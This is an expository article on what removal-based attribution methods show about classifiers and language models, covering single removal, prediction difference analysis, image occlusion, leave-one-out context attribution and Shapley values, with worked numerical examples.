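# What a change in a model's prediction shows after a feature is removed

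## What removing a feature means and what is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Most classifiers first compute a class probability, a number between 0 and 1, for each class, and these probabilities sum to 1. A bank's classifier might read a loan application and return 0.80 for "will repay" and 0.20 for "will default". Someone who wants to know where the 0.80 came from can remove part of the application, run the classifier again and compare the new probability for "will repay" with the original.

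A feature is one part of an input that an analyst can remove separately, such as a column in a table, a patch of an image or a word in a sentence. A concept is a property that people can name, such as an applicant's gender. It may be spread over many features, which can make it harder to remove than a single column. For example, a form with no gender column can still indicate gender through the applicant's first name, occupation and employment history.

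### The removal effect

Suppose the analyst removes the applicant's income and the probability of "will repay" falls from 0.80 to 0.55. The removal effect is the output on the original input minus the output with the feature removed, so it is positive when removing the feature lowers the output. Here it is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. If the probability had risen to 0.90 instead, the effect would have been −0.10.

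In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) explain how people usually interpret these numbers. Their paper extends prediction difference analysis, a method Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008. A positive effect means that the feature was evidence for the class. A negative effect means that it was evidence against the class, so removing it makes the classifier more certain. A small effect means that the feature was not important for the decision, in the sense that removing it barely changes the output. In one of their examples, an image classifier predicts "cockatoo", and the bird's face is evidence for that class while parts of its body are evidence against it. They think this is most likely because the body counted towards the runner-up class, white wolf.

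The sign of a removal effect depends on both the feature and the class. Removing income lowers the probability of "will repay" by 0.25 and so must raise that of "will default" by 0.25, which gives income a removal effect of −0.25 for "will default". Even with a thousand classes, a feature's removal effects across all of them sum to zero.

Near 0 and 1, some large changes in a prediction look tiny when measured as differences in probability. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is only 0.009, yet the probability the model assigns to all other classes combined has grown tenfold. Many analysts therefore use log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). Zintgraf and colleagues use base 2, in which a probability of 0.80 has log odds of 2 and 0.55 has log odds of about 0.29, so the effect of removing income is about 1.71. The fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is 3.3 on this scale, while an equal fall in probability from 0.509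 to 0.500 is 0.05.

The two scales always give an effect the same sign, because log odds rise whenever the probability does, but they can rank features differently. Suppose a prediction is 0.90, and removing one feature lowers it to 0.80 while removing another raises it to 0.98. In probabilities the effects are 0.10 and −0.08, so the supporting feature has a slightly larger effect. In log odds they are 1.17 and −2.44, so the opposing feature's effect is about twice as large. There is no official scale, and *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) uses the plain difference between two probabilities for the same kind of analysis.

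### Three choices in every removal method

There are many ways to remove a feature and measure what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing methods that work by removal, many of which had been presented as quite different from one another. Three choices are enough to specify any of them: how the method removes features, which model output it measures, and how it summarises the effects.

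Most models require a value for every feature, so an analyst who wants to remove income has to put something in its place, called the replacement. The replacement can be a fixed value, such as zero or a gray patch, or a blur. It can also be a set of values drawn from the feature's overall distribution (marginal replacement) or from the values that are plausible given the other features (conditional replacement). With drawn values, the "after" figure is an average, so the 0.55 in the loan case might be the average prediction over ten runs with ten different incomes. The analyst can instead train a new model without the feature, but this takes more computation.

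The output being measured is often the probability of one class or its log odds, but it can also be the model's error. Error depends on the true label, so a change in error shows whether the feature makes the prediction more accurate, not just whether it raises or lowers the probability.

A toy model from Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, shows how much can hang on this. It has three features, each either 0 or 1, and it computes

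0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃,

returning class 1 when the sum is at least 0.5. Let all three features be 1, so that the sum is 0.6, and let removal mean setting a feature to 0. Removing x₂ brings the sum down to 0.5, and the model still returns class 1. Someone who watches the class finds a removal effect of zero and might call x₂ irrelevant; someone who watches the sum finds an effect of 0.1 and calls it supportive. Both have done the arithmetic correctly.

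In image classifiers, raw scores and probabilities also differ because the last step of the network turns the raw scores of all classes into probabilities that sum to 1, so each class's probability depends on the scores of every class. A drop in one class's probability can therefore mean less evidence for that class or more for another. Zintgraf and colleagues show this with a photograph of an elephant for which the network's top three classes are all kinds of elephant. The maps of supportive regions look similar for the three classes when they are based on raw scores, but differ when they are based on probabilities. The ears are crucial to this difference because they distinguish one kind of elephant from another.

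The remaining choice is how to boil the effects down. The simplest summary removes each feature on its own while all the others keep their actual values, which is single removal. In their shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), Covert and colleagues write it as

aᵢ = u(D) − u(D∖{i}),

where D is the full set of features and u gives the watched output when only the features in the brackets are available. An analyst can also go the other way, starting from nothing and adding one feature:

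aᵢ = u({i}) − u(∅).

The two formulas can give different effects for the same feature. In the toy model, removing x₁ from the full input changes the class, so the first formula gives x₁ an effect of 1. Adding x₁ to an empty input raises the sum only to 0.4, which leaves the class at 0, so the second formula gives x₁ an effect of 0. Other methods average over all combinations of features, as Shapley values do, or search for a small set of features that keeps the output high by itself. Removing one feature at a time is appealing partly because it takes less computation. With 20 features, it requires 20 reduced inputs, whereas covering every subset requires more than a million.

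These choices can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods for their experiments by doing so. "The effect of removing income" therefore has no definite value until these choices are made. Two analysts can report different numbers for the same model and the same applicant without either being wrong.

### Depends on, goes with, causes

Even when the number is settled, "income mattered" can mean that the model's output depends on income, that income is associated with repayment in the data, so knowing one helps to guess the other, or that income causes repayment, so raising someone's income would change whether they repay. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines each sense by the condition under which a feature is irrelevant. The model does not depend on a feature if its output stays the same whatever value the feature takes, anywhere in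 the input space. A feature is not associated with the outcome if the two are statistically independent. It has no causal effect if setting it to different values by intervention leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged.

Even in ordinary situations, a model's outputs can depend on a feature that has no association with the outcome. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a standard tree-based model on 20 random features to predict a target unrelated to any of them. With little training data, the model picked up chance patterns. An attribution method that looks only at outputs showed that they depended on the features. But scrambling any one feature did not reduce the model's accuracy on new data, because the model could not predict the target there in the first place.

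A feature can also be associated with the outcome without the model depending on it. Raskutti and colleagues give an example with two identical columns and a model whose formula contains only the second. The first column predicts the outcome perfectly, but removing it does not change the model's predictions.

The change in prediction shows even less about whether a feature causes the outcome. Molnar and colleagues also simulated a small system with five features and fitted a linear model that explained 94% of the variance. The coefficients were nearly equal in size for all five features, though three of the features did not cause the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X causes M and M causes the outcome. Although X is a cause, adding it to a model that already has M does not improve the predictions.

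"Associated" is ambiguous, because a feature can be uninformative by itself and informative alongside others. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is whether they differ, one coin's result doesn't help predict the outcome, but the two results together determine it. Suppressor variables, which help by cancelling noise in another feature, are a related case. Raskutti and colleagues therefore define association twice, once for the feature alone and once given all the other features.

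If an experimenter assigns a feature at random, as in a clinical trial, the feature is associated with the outcome if and only if it causes the outcome. In most datasets used to train classifiers, the features were not assigned at random.

A removal effect on a class probability bears directly on only one of the three claims, that the output depends on the feature. If the analyst changes one feature and keeps the other features and the model the same, any nonzero effect proves this dependence, since nothing else changed. Retraining without the feature loses this guarantee because the second probability comes from a different model. The other two claims concern the true outcome, which isn't used in calculating the difference between the two predicted probabilities.

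Causal language can blur the difference between what affects the model's prediction and what affects the outcome in the world. Covert and colleagues call explaining a prediction a causal question, which is right for the model, because the analyst intervened on an input and the output changed. They separate this from whether the feature causes the outcome in the world, which is hard to establish from observational data. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, describe the same before-and-after difference as inherently an association. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Cheng, Xu and colleagues are asking about the outcome. They also study the conditions under which the difference does indicate a direct cause, though unrecorded features limit this interpretation.

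### Attribution and counterfactual explanation

Removal methods mostly produce attributions, which score each feature of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change to the input that would alter the prediction, for example "with an income £4,000 higher, the bank would have approved the loan".

The toy model has two such changes when all its features are 1. Setting x₁ to 0 flips the class, and so does setting x₂ and x₃ to 0 together. Removing one feature at a time and checking whether the class flips gives x₂ and x₃ each a score of zero, so this method misses the second change.

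Removal methods and counterfactual explanations are still related. Removing something to see what difference it made is what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, and Covert and colleagues trace the logic back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. They also think that removal methods can convey more information, since showing how much each feature matters would take many separate counterfactuals. But someone who has been refused a loan may well prefer a single counterfactual.

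In practice, explanation methods can disagree widely about which features matter. Mothilal and colleagues compared methods on a model with more than 200 features that predicted whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, ranked the triage features highest. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the prediction, gave more weight to the patient's chief complaint, and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, gave more weight to demographic features. LIME and SHAP are both attribution methods, so the type of explanation cannot fully explain the disagreement. Counterfactual explanations also differ among themselves. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types and groups them into necessary and sufficient reasons.

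These differences reflect four views of what makes a feature or concept relevant. On the single-removal view, relevance is the change in the output when one feature is removed and the rest stay, and the sign of the change shows whether the feature supports or opposes the output. On the combinations view, removing one feature is not enough, because features can substitute for each other or work only together, so relevance is a feature's contribution across all the combinations in which it might appear. On the logical view, a feature is relevant when it belongs to a minimal set of values that fixes the predicted class whatever the other features are. Such a set is called a sufficient reason or, in the terminology that *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reviews, an abductive explanation. On the causal view, a concept is relevant when changing it in the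 process that produces the input, and letting the effects of that change follow, alters the model's output.

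## The view that one removal shows support, opposition or irrelevance

An applicant refused by a bank might ask what the classifier would have returned if her income had been left out of the application. The analyst can answer this directly with single removal, by taking out only the income and running the same classifier again. LIME instead relies on a linear model, which may match the classifier poorly.

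The answer describes the classifier rather than the world, which is arguably a strength. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, points out that the true causes behind real data are usually hidden, so in practice people can only explain how a particular model reaches its predictions. Such an explanation can be correct even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts that a reliable applicant will default, and removing her postcode lowers the predicted probability of default from 0.70 to 0.40. Her postcode did raise the predicted probability, even if it has little to do with her reliability.

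Even with ten replacement values for each of 20 features, the analyst runs the classifier only 201 times, including the original run. She doesn't need to know how the classifier works, so she can use the same procedure on a decision tree and a neural network and compare how they treat the same applicant.

The result also has a direction. A list of the most important features might put income and a missed payment both at the top, without showing that income helped the applicant and the missed payment hurt her. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know which parts of the form counted against her.

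### Prediction difference analysis

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, turned this idea into a general method, prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja's later article calls EXPLAIN. Few classifiers accept an input with a value marked "unknown", and retraining a large model without each feature in turn takes too long. The method instead imitates missing knowledge by averaging. The analyst sets the feature to each value it could take, records the prediction each time, and weights the predictions by how common each value is in the data:

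p(c | x∖i) ≈ Σₛ p(aₛ) · p(c | x with feature i set to aₛ).

Here c is the class, x is the input, x∖i is the input without feature i, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the values that feature i can take. For a numerical feature such as income, the analyst divides the range into intervals and uses the midpoint of each interval as a replacement. The weights do not depend on the applicant's other features, a choice that later researchers dispute.

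In the loan example, suppose half of all applicants have low incomes, a quarter middle and a quarter high. With everything else on this applicant's form unchanged, the classifier returns 0.40 for a low income, 0.60 for a middle income and 0.80 for a high one. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.55, which is the "after" figure from the earlier example. The applicant's own income is high, so a quarter of the weight in this average falls on her own income level. The removal effect therefore compares the prediction for her income with the average prediction across all applicants' incomes, and a feature value that nearly everyone shares will have a small effect even if the classifier relies heavily on that feature.

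Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offer three scales for comparing the original probability (p in the table) with the average probability after removal (p′).

| Scale | Formula | "Will repay" (0.80 to 0.55) | "Will default" (0.20 to 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | p − p′ | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Information difference | log₂ p − log₂ p′ | 0.54 | −1.17 |
| Weight of evidence | log₂(p/(1−p)) − log₂(p′/(1−p′)) | 1.71 | −1.71 |

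The information difference is the number of extra bits needed to learn that the class is c after the feature is removed. Weight of evidence is the difference in log odds. Only the information difference gives the two classes values of different sizes, because it responds mostly to changes at low probabilities. When a probability falls from 0.999 to 0.990, the information difference is only 0.013, while the weight of evidence is 3.3.

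### A rule with four features

A rule simple enough to check by hand shows how the method behaves. There are four features, A1 to A4, each either 0 or 1. The class is 1 when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, and 0 otherwise, so A4 has no effect. In this example, the classifier has learned the rule perfectly, and both values of each feature are equally common.

The input (1,0,0,1) belongs to class 1, so the classifier gives that class a probability of 1. To remove A1, the analyst averages this probability over both values of A1. The probability is 1 when A1 is 1 and 0 when A1 is 0, so the average is 0.5. Removing A2 or A3 also gives 0.5, because A2 and A3 are equal for only one of the two values tried. Changing A4 has no effect, so the average stays at 1. The weight of evidence is 4.09 for each of A1, A2 and A3, and 0 for A4, as someone who knew the rule would expect.

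The figure of 4.09 depends on a correction. The log odds of a probability of 1 are infinite, so the method first replaces each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of classes. With N = 16, the number of combinations of four binary features, and K = 2, a probability of 1 becomes 17/18. That is odds of 17 to 1, and log₂ 17 is 4.09. With 1,000 training examples, a classifier that had learned the same rule would give a score of 9.97. So when a prediction is certain, the size of a weight of evidence partly depends on the amount of training data. The correction doesn't affect which scores are zero or which are positive.

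The same arithmetic gives scores for every other input. Each score in this table is for the class that the classifier predicts, and A4's score is always 0.

| A1, A2, A3 | Predicted class | Score of A1 | Score of A2 | Score of A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,0,0 or 1,1,1 | 1 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 1,0,1 or 1,1,0 | 0 | 0 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 0,0,0 or 0,1,1 | 0 | 4.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0,0,1 or 0,1,0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

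The scores in the first three rows are easy to defend. For example, when A1 is 1 but A2 and A3 differ, only the mismatch keeps the input out of class 1, and all the credit goes to A2 and A3.

The last row includes the input (0,0,1,0), for which all four features get 0. The input fails the rule in two ways, because A1 is 0 and A2 differs from A3. Either failure is enough for class 0, so no single replacement changes the class, although changing A1 and A2 together would. Someone who reads a score of zero as irrelevance would have to conclude that no feature affected the prediction. Robnik-Šikonja names this as the main disadvantage of removing one feature at a time, because the scores can be unintuitive when either of two conditions is enough or when features are redundant. Under this rule, the problem affects a quarter of all possible inputs.

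Each zero still correctly shows that removing that feature alone would not have changed the prediction. It is a mistake to infer from this that the feature had nothing to do with the prediction.

Removing one feature at a time can detect many features that work only in combination. Robnik-Šikonja gives the example of a class that is 1 when an odd number of A1, A2 and A3 are 1. None of these features predicts the class by itself. But when the analyst removes one and keeps the other two, the probability of the predicted class falls from 1 to 0.5, so all three get a positive score. The weakness comes from redundancy, when one part of the input would be enough if another were missing.

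The scores also don't divide a prediction into shares. Many attribution methods aim for what *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and some reference output. For (1,0,0,1), the reference could be 0.25, the average probability of class 1 over all inputs. The scores would then have to add up to 0.75, but the three probability differences add up to 1.5. For (0,0,1,0) and class 0, the scores would have to add up to 0.25, but they add up to 0. So an effect of 0.25 for income doesn't mean that income supplied 0.25 of the applicant's 0.80.

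### Patches of an image

Removal is harder to apply to photographs, which have tens of thousands of pixels that each mean little alone. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus moved a gray patch across a photograph and tracked how the probability of the correct class changed, a method now called occlusion. If the probability drops when the patch covers a dog's face, the face supported the prediction.

Zintgraf and colleagues wanted a more careful way to take information out of the image. Their version of prediction difference analysis works as follows:

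1. Choose a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and a larger square of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Fill the small square with random pixel values that are plausible given the surrounding pixels in the larger square.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are ten probabilities, and average them.
5. Calculate the weight of evidence from the original probability and this average, and add it to a running total for every pixel in the small square.
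6. Repeat all this for every possible position of the small square, then divide each pixel's total by the number of squares that included it.

Each pixel that isn't near an edge lies in 100 squares, so its final score is the average of 100 removal effects. The scores form a map the size of the image, with evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue.

Step 2 requires a model of what image patches look like. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling fitted a multivariate normal distribution to about 25,000 patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A patch gets a high score only if it affects the classifier's output and is hard to predict from its surroundings. A patch in the middle of a clear blue sky gets a low score because its replacement looks almost the same as the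 original.

The maps show what a particular network responds to, which isn't always what a person would point to. The cockatoo map, in which parts of the bird's own body are evidence against "cockatoo", comes from the network GoogLeNet. In the 2016 version, the same network's map of a tabby cat is red on the ear and blue over large parts of the face. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the face looks more like another kind of cat's. They also show a penguin whose head is evidence for the predicted class in one network, VGG, and against it in another, AlexNet. The sign therefore depends on the model as well as the image.

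These signs are an advantage over the older sensitivity maps, which show how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the class score. Sensitivity also has a sign, but it shows whether brightening the pixel slightly would raise the score. It doesn't show whether what is already in the picture counts for or against the class.

Some maps suggest why a network relies on a part of the image. For a photograph of a hot-air balloon, VGG's map gives the basket by far the most weight. The network's second choice was "parachute", and Zintgraf and colleagues presume that it learned to tell the two apart by whether a square basket or a person hangs underneath. This is a guess, since the map shows only that the basket raised the probability of "balloon".

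Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the method on brain scans from 100 people with HIV and 70 people without it, using a linear classifier that was right 69.3% of the time. Neuroscientists often explain such a classifier by plotting its weights, which are the same for every patient. The removal maps were less noisy than the weight plots and differed between patients, which is more useful to a doctor assessing one patient. They present this as a demonstration and claim no medical validity for it.

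Removing one small square at a time from an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes more than 460,000 runs of the classifier, because the square has 46,225 possible positions and each needs ten draws. On a graphics processor, analysing one image took an average of 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG.

The size of the removed square also affects the result. Zintgraf and colleagues expected that removing a single pixel would have no effect, but it had a measurable one. They found the signs hard to interpret with such small squares, however, and recommend larger ones for seeing which parts of an image count for or against a class. Squares that are too large make the map blurry. This is awkward for the single-removal view because the direction of an effect is one of its main attractions, and an analyst can read that direction only after choosing a suitable feature size. The maps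 at different sizes are not simple averages of each other, so larger squares do not merely smooth out one underlying map.

The same trade-off still applies in pathology. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining how models read tissue images, says that occlusion tests importance directly and works with any model, but warns that a large mask may remove several features at once and a small one can give noisy, unstable results.

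An analyst can also remove something from inside the network. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) does this with a model that grades prostate cancer. It sets a group of named internal features to zero, leaves the others unchanged and measures how far the probability of the relevant grade falls. As a control, it does the same with 20 random groups of unnamed features that match the named group in size and in how often they are active. Removing almost anything from a network may disturb its output, so this comparison shows how much of the fall is specific to the named features.

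### Parts of a prompt

In 2025 and 2026, researchers often applied single removal to language models, usually calling it "leave-one-out". People give these models long prompts full of search results or documents, and they may want to know which passages a response relied on to help them credit sources, cut useless text from the prompt or detect a passage that someone planted to mislead the model.

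Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the effect of a passage as

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C∖sᵢ),

where R is the response that the model originally gave, Q is the question, C is the set of passages in the prompt and sᵢ is the passage to remove. The analyst does not ask for a new response. She keeps the original one and calculates how likely the model would have been to produce it without the passage.

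This takes one run of the model for each passage, plus one for the full prompt, which can take far more computation than generating the response did. Liu and colleagues therefore reuse calculations that the runs share, remove whole paragraphs before testing individual sentences, and use a small model to estimate the effects in a larger one from the same family. Together, these methods can make the process more than 300 times faster.

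A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. Removing each token in turn from a prompt of n tokens takes n runs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that estimates all n results to within an error proportional to ε. It needs on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε evaluations, however long the prompt is. If ε is 0.01, this is about 215 times a constant. The guarantee requires the model's output to respond smoothly enough as tokens fade out, a condition they call stability. Their experiments on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with stability. They also prove that, under this condition, no algorithm restricted to the same kind of evaluations can do substantially better.

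Removing a single feature can reveal a dependence that people would not expect. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed one word at a time while a model was reasoning through a question. In one case, the model's most likely next word was "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. Deleting an earlier "and" cut this to 8.5%, and "significant" became the most likely next word at 12.1%. On the single-removal view, "and" supported "complete". This is true in the sense that the output depended on "and", but it is much harder to see "and" as a reason for the choice.

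Jiang and colleagues then took words whose removal had changed the most likely next word and asked the same model whether removing them would make a difference. The models wrongly answered no for 10.7% to 79.7% of these words, depending on the model and dataset. In a sample of 150 such words, human annotators agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. The removal test is better evidence of what affects the output than the model's own account. But the annotators judged whether the reasoning needed the word, and removal can't settle that.

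When they tried to improve the models' reasoning by finding harmful words in the prompt, the words with the largest effects were often numbers that the problem required. So they suppressed the word with the largest effect among those that the model classified as unimportant, which raised accuracy by up to 8.9 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems. Choosing by effect size alone did not work as well.

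Researchers also disagree about whether to keep the sign of the removal effect. When Jiang and colleagues measure a prompt word's effect on a whole response, they discard the sign, because a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) keeps the sign in its test for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The test removes one earlier step and measures how much less likely a later action becomes.

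*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps only the positive effects and converts them into shares of their total. The procedure is meant to distinguish between what in a response came from the prompt and what the model had already learned in training. It treats a passage with at least an average share as a source of the response, and a smaller share as a sign that the model's existing knowledge was enough.

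The problem with (0,0,1,0) also affects this use of small effects. Suppose that two search results report the same fact, and the response repeats it. If the analyst removes one result, the model can still get the fact from the other, so both may have effects close to zero. The procedure could then attribute the fact to the model's training, even though the prompt supplied it twice. Liu and colleagues found that the summed effects of the sentences in a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of removing the whole paragraph. That suggests that sentences in the same paragraph seldom substituted for each other in their data, but two news reports about the same event usually overlap much more.

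## The view that a feature must be removed in every combination

Removing one feature at a time can miss the influence of two search results that report the same fact, or of any two features that can substitute for each other. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the problem with the expression "1 OR 1". Someone asked for its value can still answer 1 when either input is hidden, because the other input is enough. If an input were irrelevant whenever hiding it made no difference, both inputs would be irrelevant, even though nothing else went into the answer.

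They call single removal "myopic" for this reason. They propose hiding the values in every possible combination, including both at once, and crediting each feature for its contribution across all the combinations.

### Averaging over every order

Suppose all the features start out hidden and the analyst reveals them one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. The change that income brings may depend on what she has already revealed. So she repeats the exercise for every possible order and takes income's average change, which is its Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley worked out the formula in 1953 as a fair way for a group of players to split what they earn together. Here the players are features and the earnings are the model's output:

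φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) ).

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the number of features, and u(S) is the output when only the features in S are available. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Removing only feature i corresponds to one term of this sum, the one where S contains every other feature. Its weight is 1/n, or 1/20 with 20 features.

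For "1 OR 1", let the output be 0 when both values are hidden. Whichever value the analyst reveals first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each value comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Removing only one value gives it a score of 0, because the other keeps the output at 1.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give each of the OR's two inputs a Shapley value of 1/8. They fill in hidden inputs at random, and a random pair makes the OR true three times in four. The average output therefore starts at 3/4 and can rise by only 1/4, which the two inputs share equally. A Shapley value thus depends on how the analyst hides features, just as a removal effect does.

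The scores have four properties that single removal doesn't always share:

- They are complete, which here means that they add up to u(D) − u(∅). Game theorists call this efficiency.
- Two features that make the same difference to every combination get the same score.
- A feature that makes no difference to any combination gets 0.
- If one game's payoffs are the sum of two others', each player's score is the sum of that player's scores in those two games.

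Shapley proved that no other scoring method has all four properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates such properties for machine learning models and proves that only Shapley values satisfy them there too. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (2017) made Shapley values one of the most common ways to explain a prediction.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko argue that completeness makes scores easier to compare between applicants and between models, because the scores always add up to a known total. They also conclude that the properties together ensure that any effect the features have on the output will be reflected in the scores. That is too strong for a single feature. A feature that never affects the output must score 0, but so can a feature whose effects cancel out. For example, a model with two yes/no features might return 0.60 for (1,1), 0.80 for (1,0), 0.70 for (0,1)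 and 0.50 for (0,0). To explain its output for (1,1), we fill in hidden values at random. Revealing the first feature before the second raises the output from 0.65 to 0.70, while revealing it after the second lowers the output from 0.65 to 0.60. The first feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 0, although single removal gives it −0.05.

### The four-feature rule and the toy model

Removing one feature at a time gave all four features of (0,0,1,0) a score of 0 under the rule that puts an input in class 1 when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3. For the Shapley values, suppose hidden features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability of class 1 is then 1/4 with everything hidden and 0 with everything revealed, so it has to fall by 1/4 at some point in every order. A4 never changes the probability, which leaves only the six orders of A1, A2 and A3 to check.

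| Order in which the analyst reveals the features | Feature that brings the probability down to 0 |
|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | A1 |
| A1, A3, A2 | A1 |
| A2, A1, A3 | A1 |
| A3, A1, A2 | A1 |
| A2, A3, A1 | A3 |
| A3, A2, A1 | A2 |

A1 is responsible in four orders out of six, so its score for class 1 is 4/6 × (−1/4) = −1/6. A2 and A3 are responsible in one order each and get −1/24. A4 gets 0, and the four scores add up to −1/4, as completeness requires. The split is uneven because A1's value rules out class 1 by itself, whereas A2's value does so only once A3's value is known.

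The two methods also differ on inputs where single removal gives sensible answers. For (1,0,0,1), single removal gives A1, A2 and A3 equal effects of 0.5 because all three are needed for the prediction. The Shapley values are 1/3 for A1 and 5/24 each for A2 and A3, which add up to 3/4, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average of 1/4. A1 has the largest Shapley value because knowing it alone also raises the probability.

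A similar contrast appears in the toy model that adds 0.4x₁, 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₃ and returns class 1 when the sum is at least 0.5. When all three features are 1 and removing a feature sets it to 0, single removal credits only x₁ with the class. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so x₂ and x₃ get some credit, because either one is enough to bring the sum to 0.5 when x₁ is present.

Shapley values split credit among interchangeable features, so each feature's score can be small. If ten search results repeat the same fact and any one would be enough, each gets a Shapley value of one tenth. An analyst who ignores scores below 0.2 would discard all ten.

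### The cost of trying every combination

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had earlier retrained the classifier for every subset of features, which is infeasible for a large model. In the 2010 paper they keep one classifier and estimate the average by sampling. The analyst draws a random order of the features and a random set of replacement values. She keeps the applicant's actual values for the features that come before income, replaces the values of those that come after it, and runs the classifier twice, once with the applicant's actual income and once with the replacement. The average difference over many draws approaches income's Shapley value. With 1,000 draws for each of 20 features, this takes 40,000 runs, compared with 201 for single removal in the earlier example.

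Both methods are still in use. R-universe's *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* describes a software package that offers both single removal and the slower all-subsets method, under the name IME.

### Reporting interactions separately

Shapley values correct the zeros that single removal gives for OR, but they lose the distinction that single removal makes between OR and AND. Suppose both inputs are 1 and removing an input sets it to 0. Under AND, whichever input the analyst reveals second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each input gets a Shapley value of 1/2, the same as under OR. The difference would matter to a loan applicant, who would be refused under AND if she lost either qualification, but under OR only if she lost both.

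Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation shows how the distinction is lost. They first calculate how much each set of features contributes beyond what its smaller subsets contribute, which they call an interaction, and then divide each interaction equally among its members. In their version of OR, each value contributes 1/4 alone, and the pair together also contributes 1/4, so the interaction is −1/4. Each value is assigned half of that, which makes its final contribution 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

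An analyst can instead leave the interaction undivided and report it next to the single effects. An extension of prediction difference analysis does this with a joint effect for each pair:

joint effect = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second.

| Rule, with both inputs 1 | Single removal | Shapley values | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
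| AND | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 |

In each row, the two single effects and the joint effect add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both inputs. So this approach also accounts for the whole change, without reducing it to one number per feature. A positive joint effect here means the inputs can replace each other, and a negative one means they depend on each other.

For (0,0,1,0) and class 1, the single effects are all 0. The joint effect is −1/4 for A1 with A2 and for A1 with A3, but 0 for A2 with A3. An analyst can see from these effects that the prediction changes only if A1 is removed together with one of the other two, but can't see this from the Shapley values of −1/6, −1/24 and −1/24.

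Testing every pair of 20 features means 190 tests, though the analyst may test only the pairs she cares about. If three features carry the same fact, testing pairs won't detect its effect, because removing any two leaves the third and every single and joint effect is 0. She would have to remove all three together. Pair scores can also be hard to interpret alone. Suppose she fills in hidden values at random and measures what a pair adds beyond the two features' separate contributions. A model that computes OR and one that computes "exactly one of the two" then give scores with the same signs for every input, differing only in size.

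### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

An applicant might read a positive score for income as advice to raise her income. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), which studies people who change their features in response to an explanation, gives a small example where such advice would backfire. The model computes x₁ − x₂², the two features are independent, and the person has x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its square averages 13 and its Shapley value for this person is −16 + 13 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the square averages 28 and the Shapley value is 12, even though raising x₂ would still lower the model's output.

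The model is the same in both populations. Its slope around x₂ = 4 is −8, so raising x₂ lowers the prediction even when the score is positive. The score compares this person's x₂ with the population's values, while the slope describes how the prediction changes if she changes x₂. If the population's values were spread evenly between 2 and about 5.7, the average square would be 16 and the score would be 0, but the prediction would be just as sensitive to x₂.

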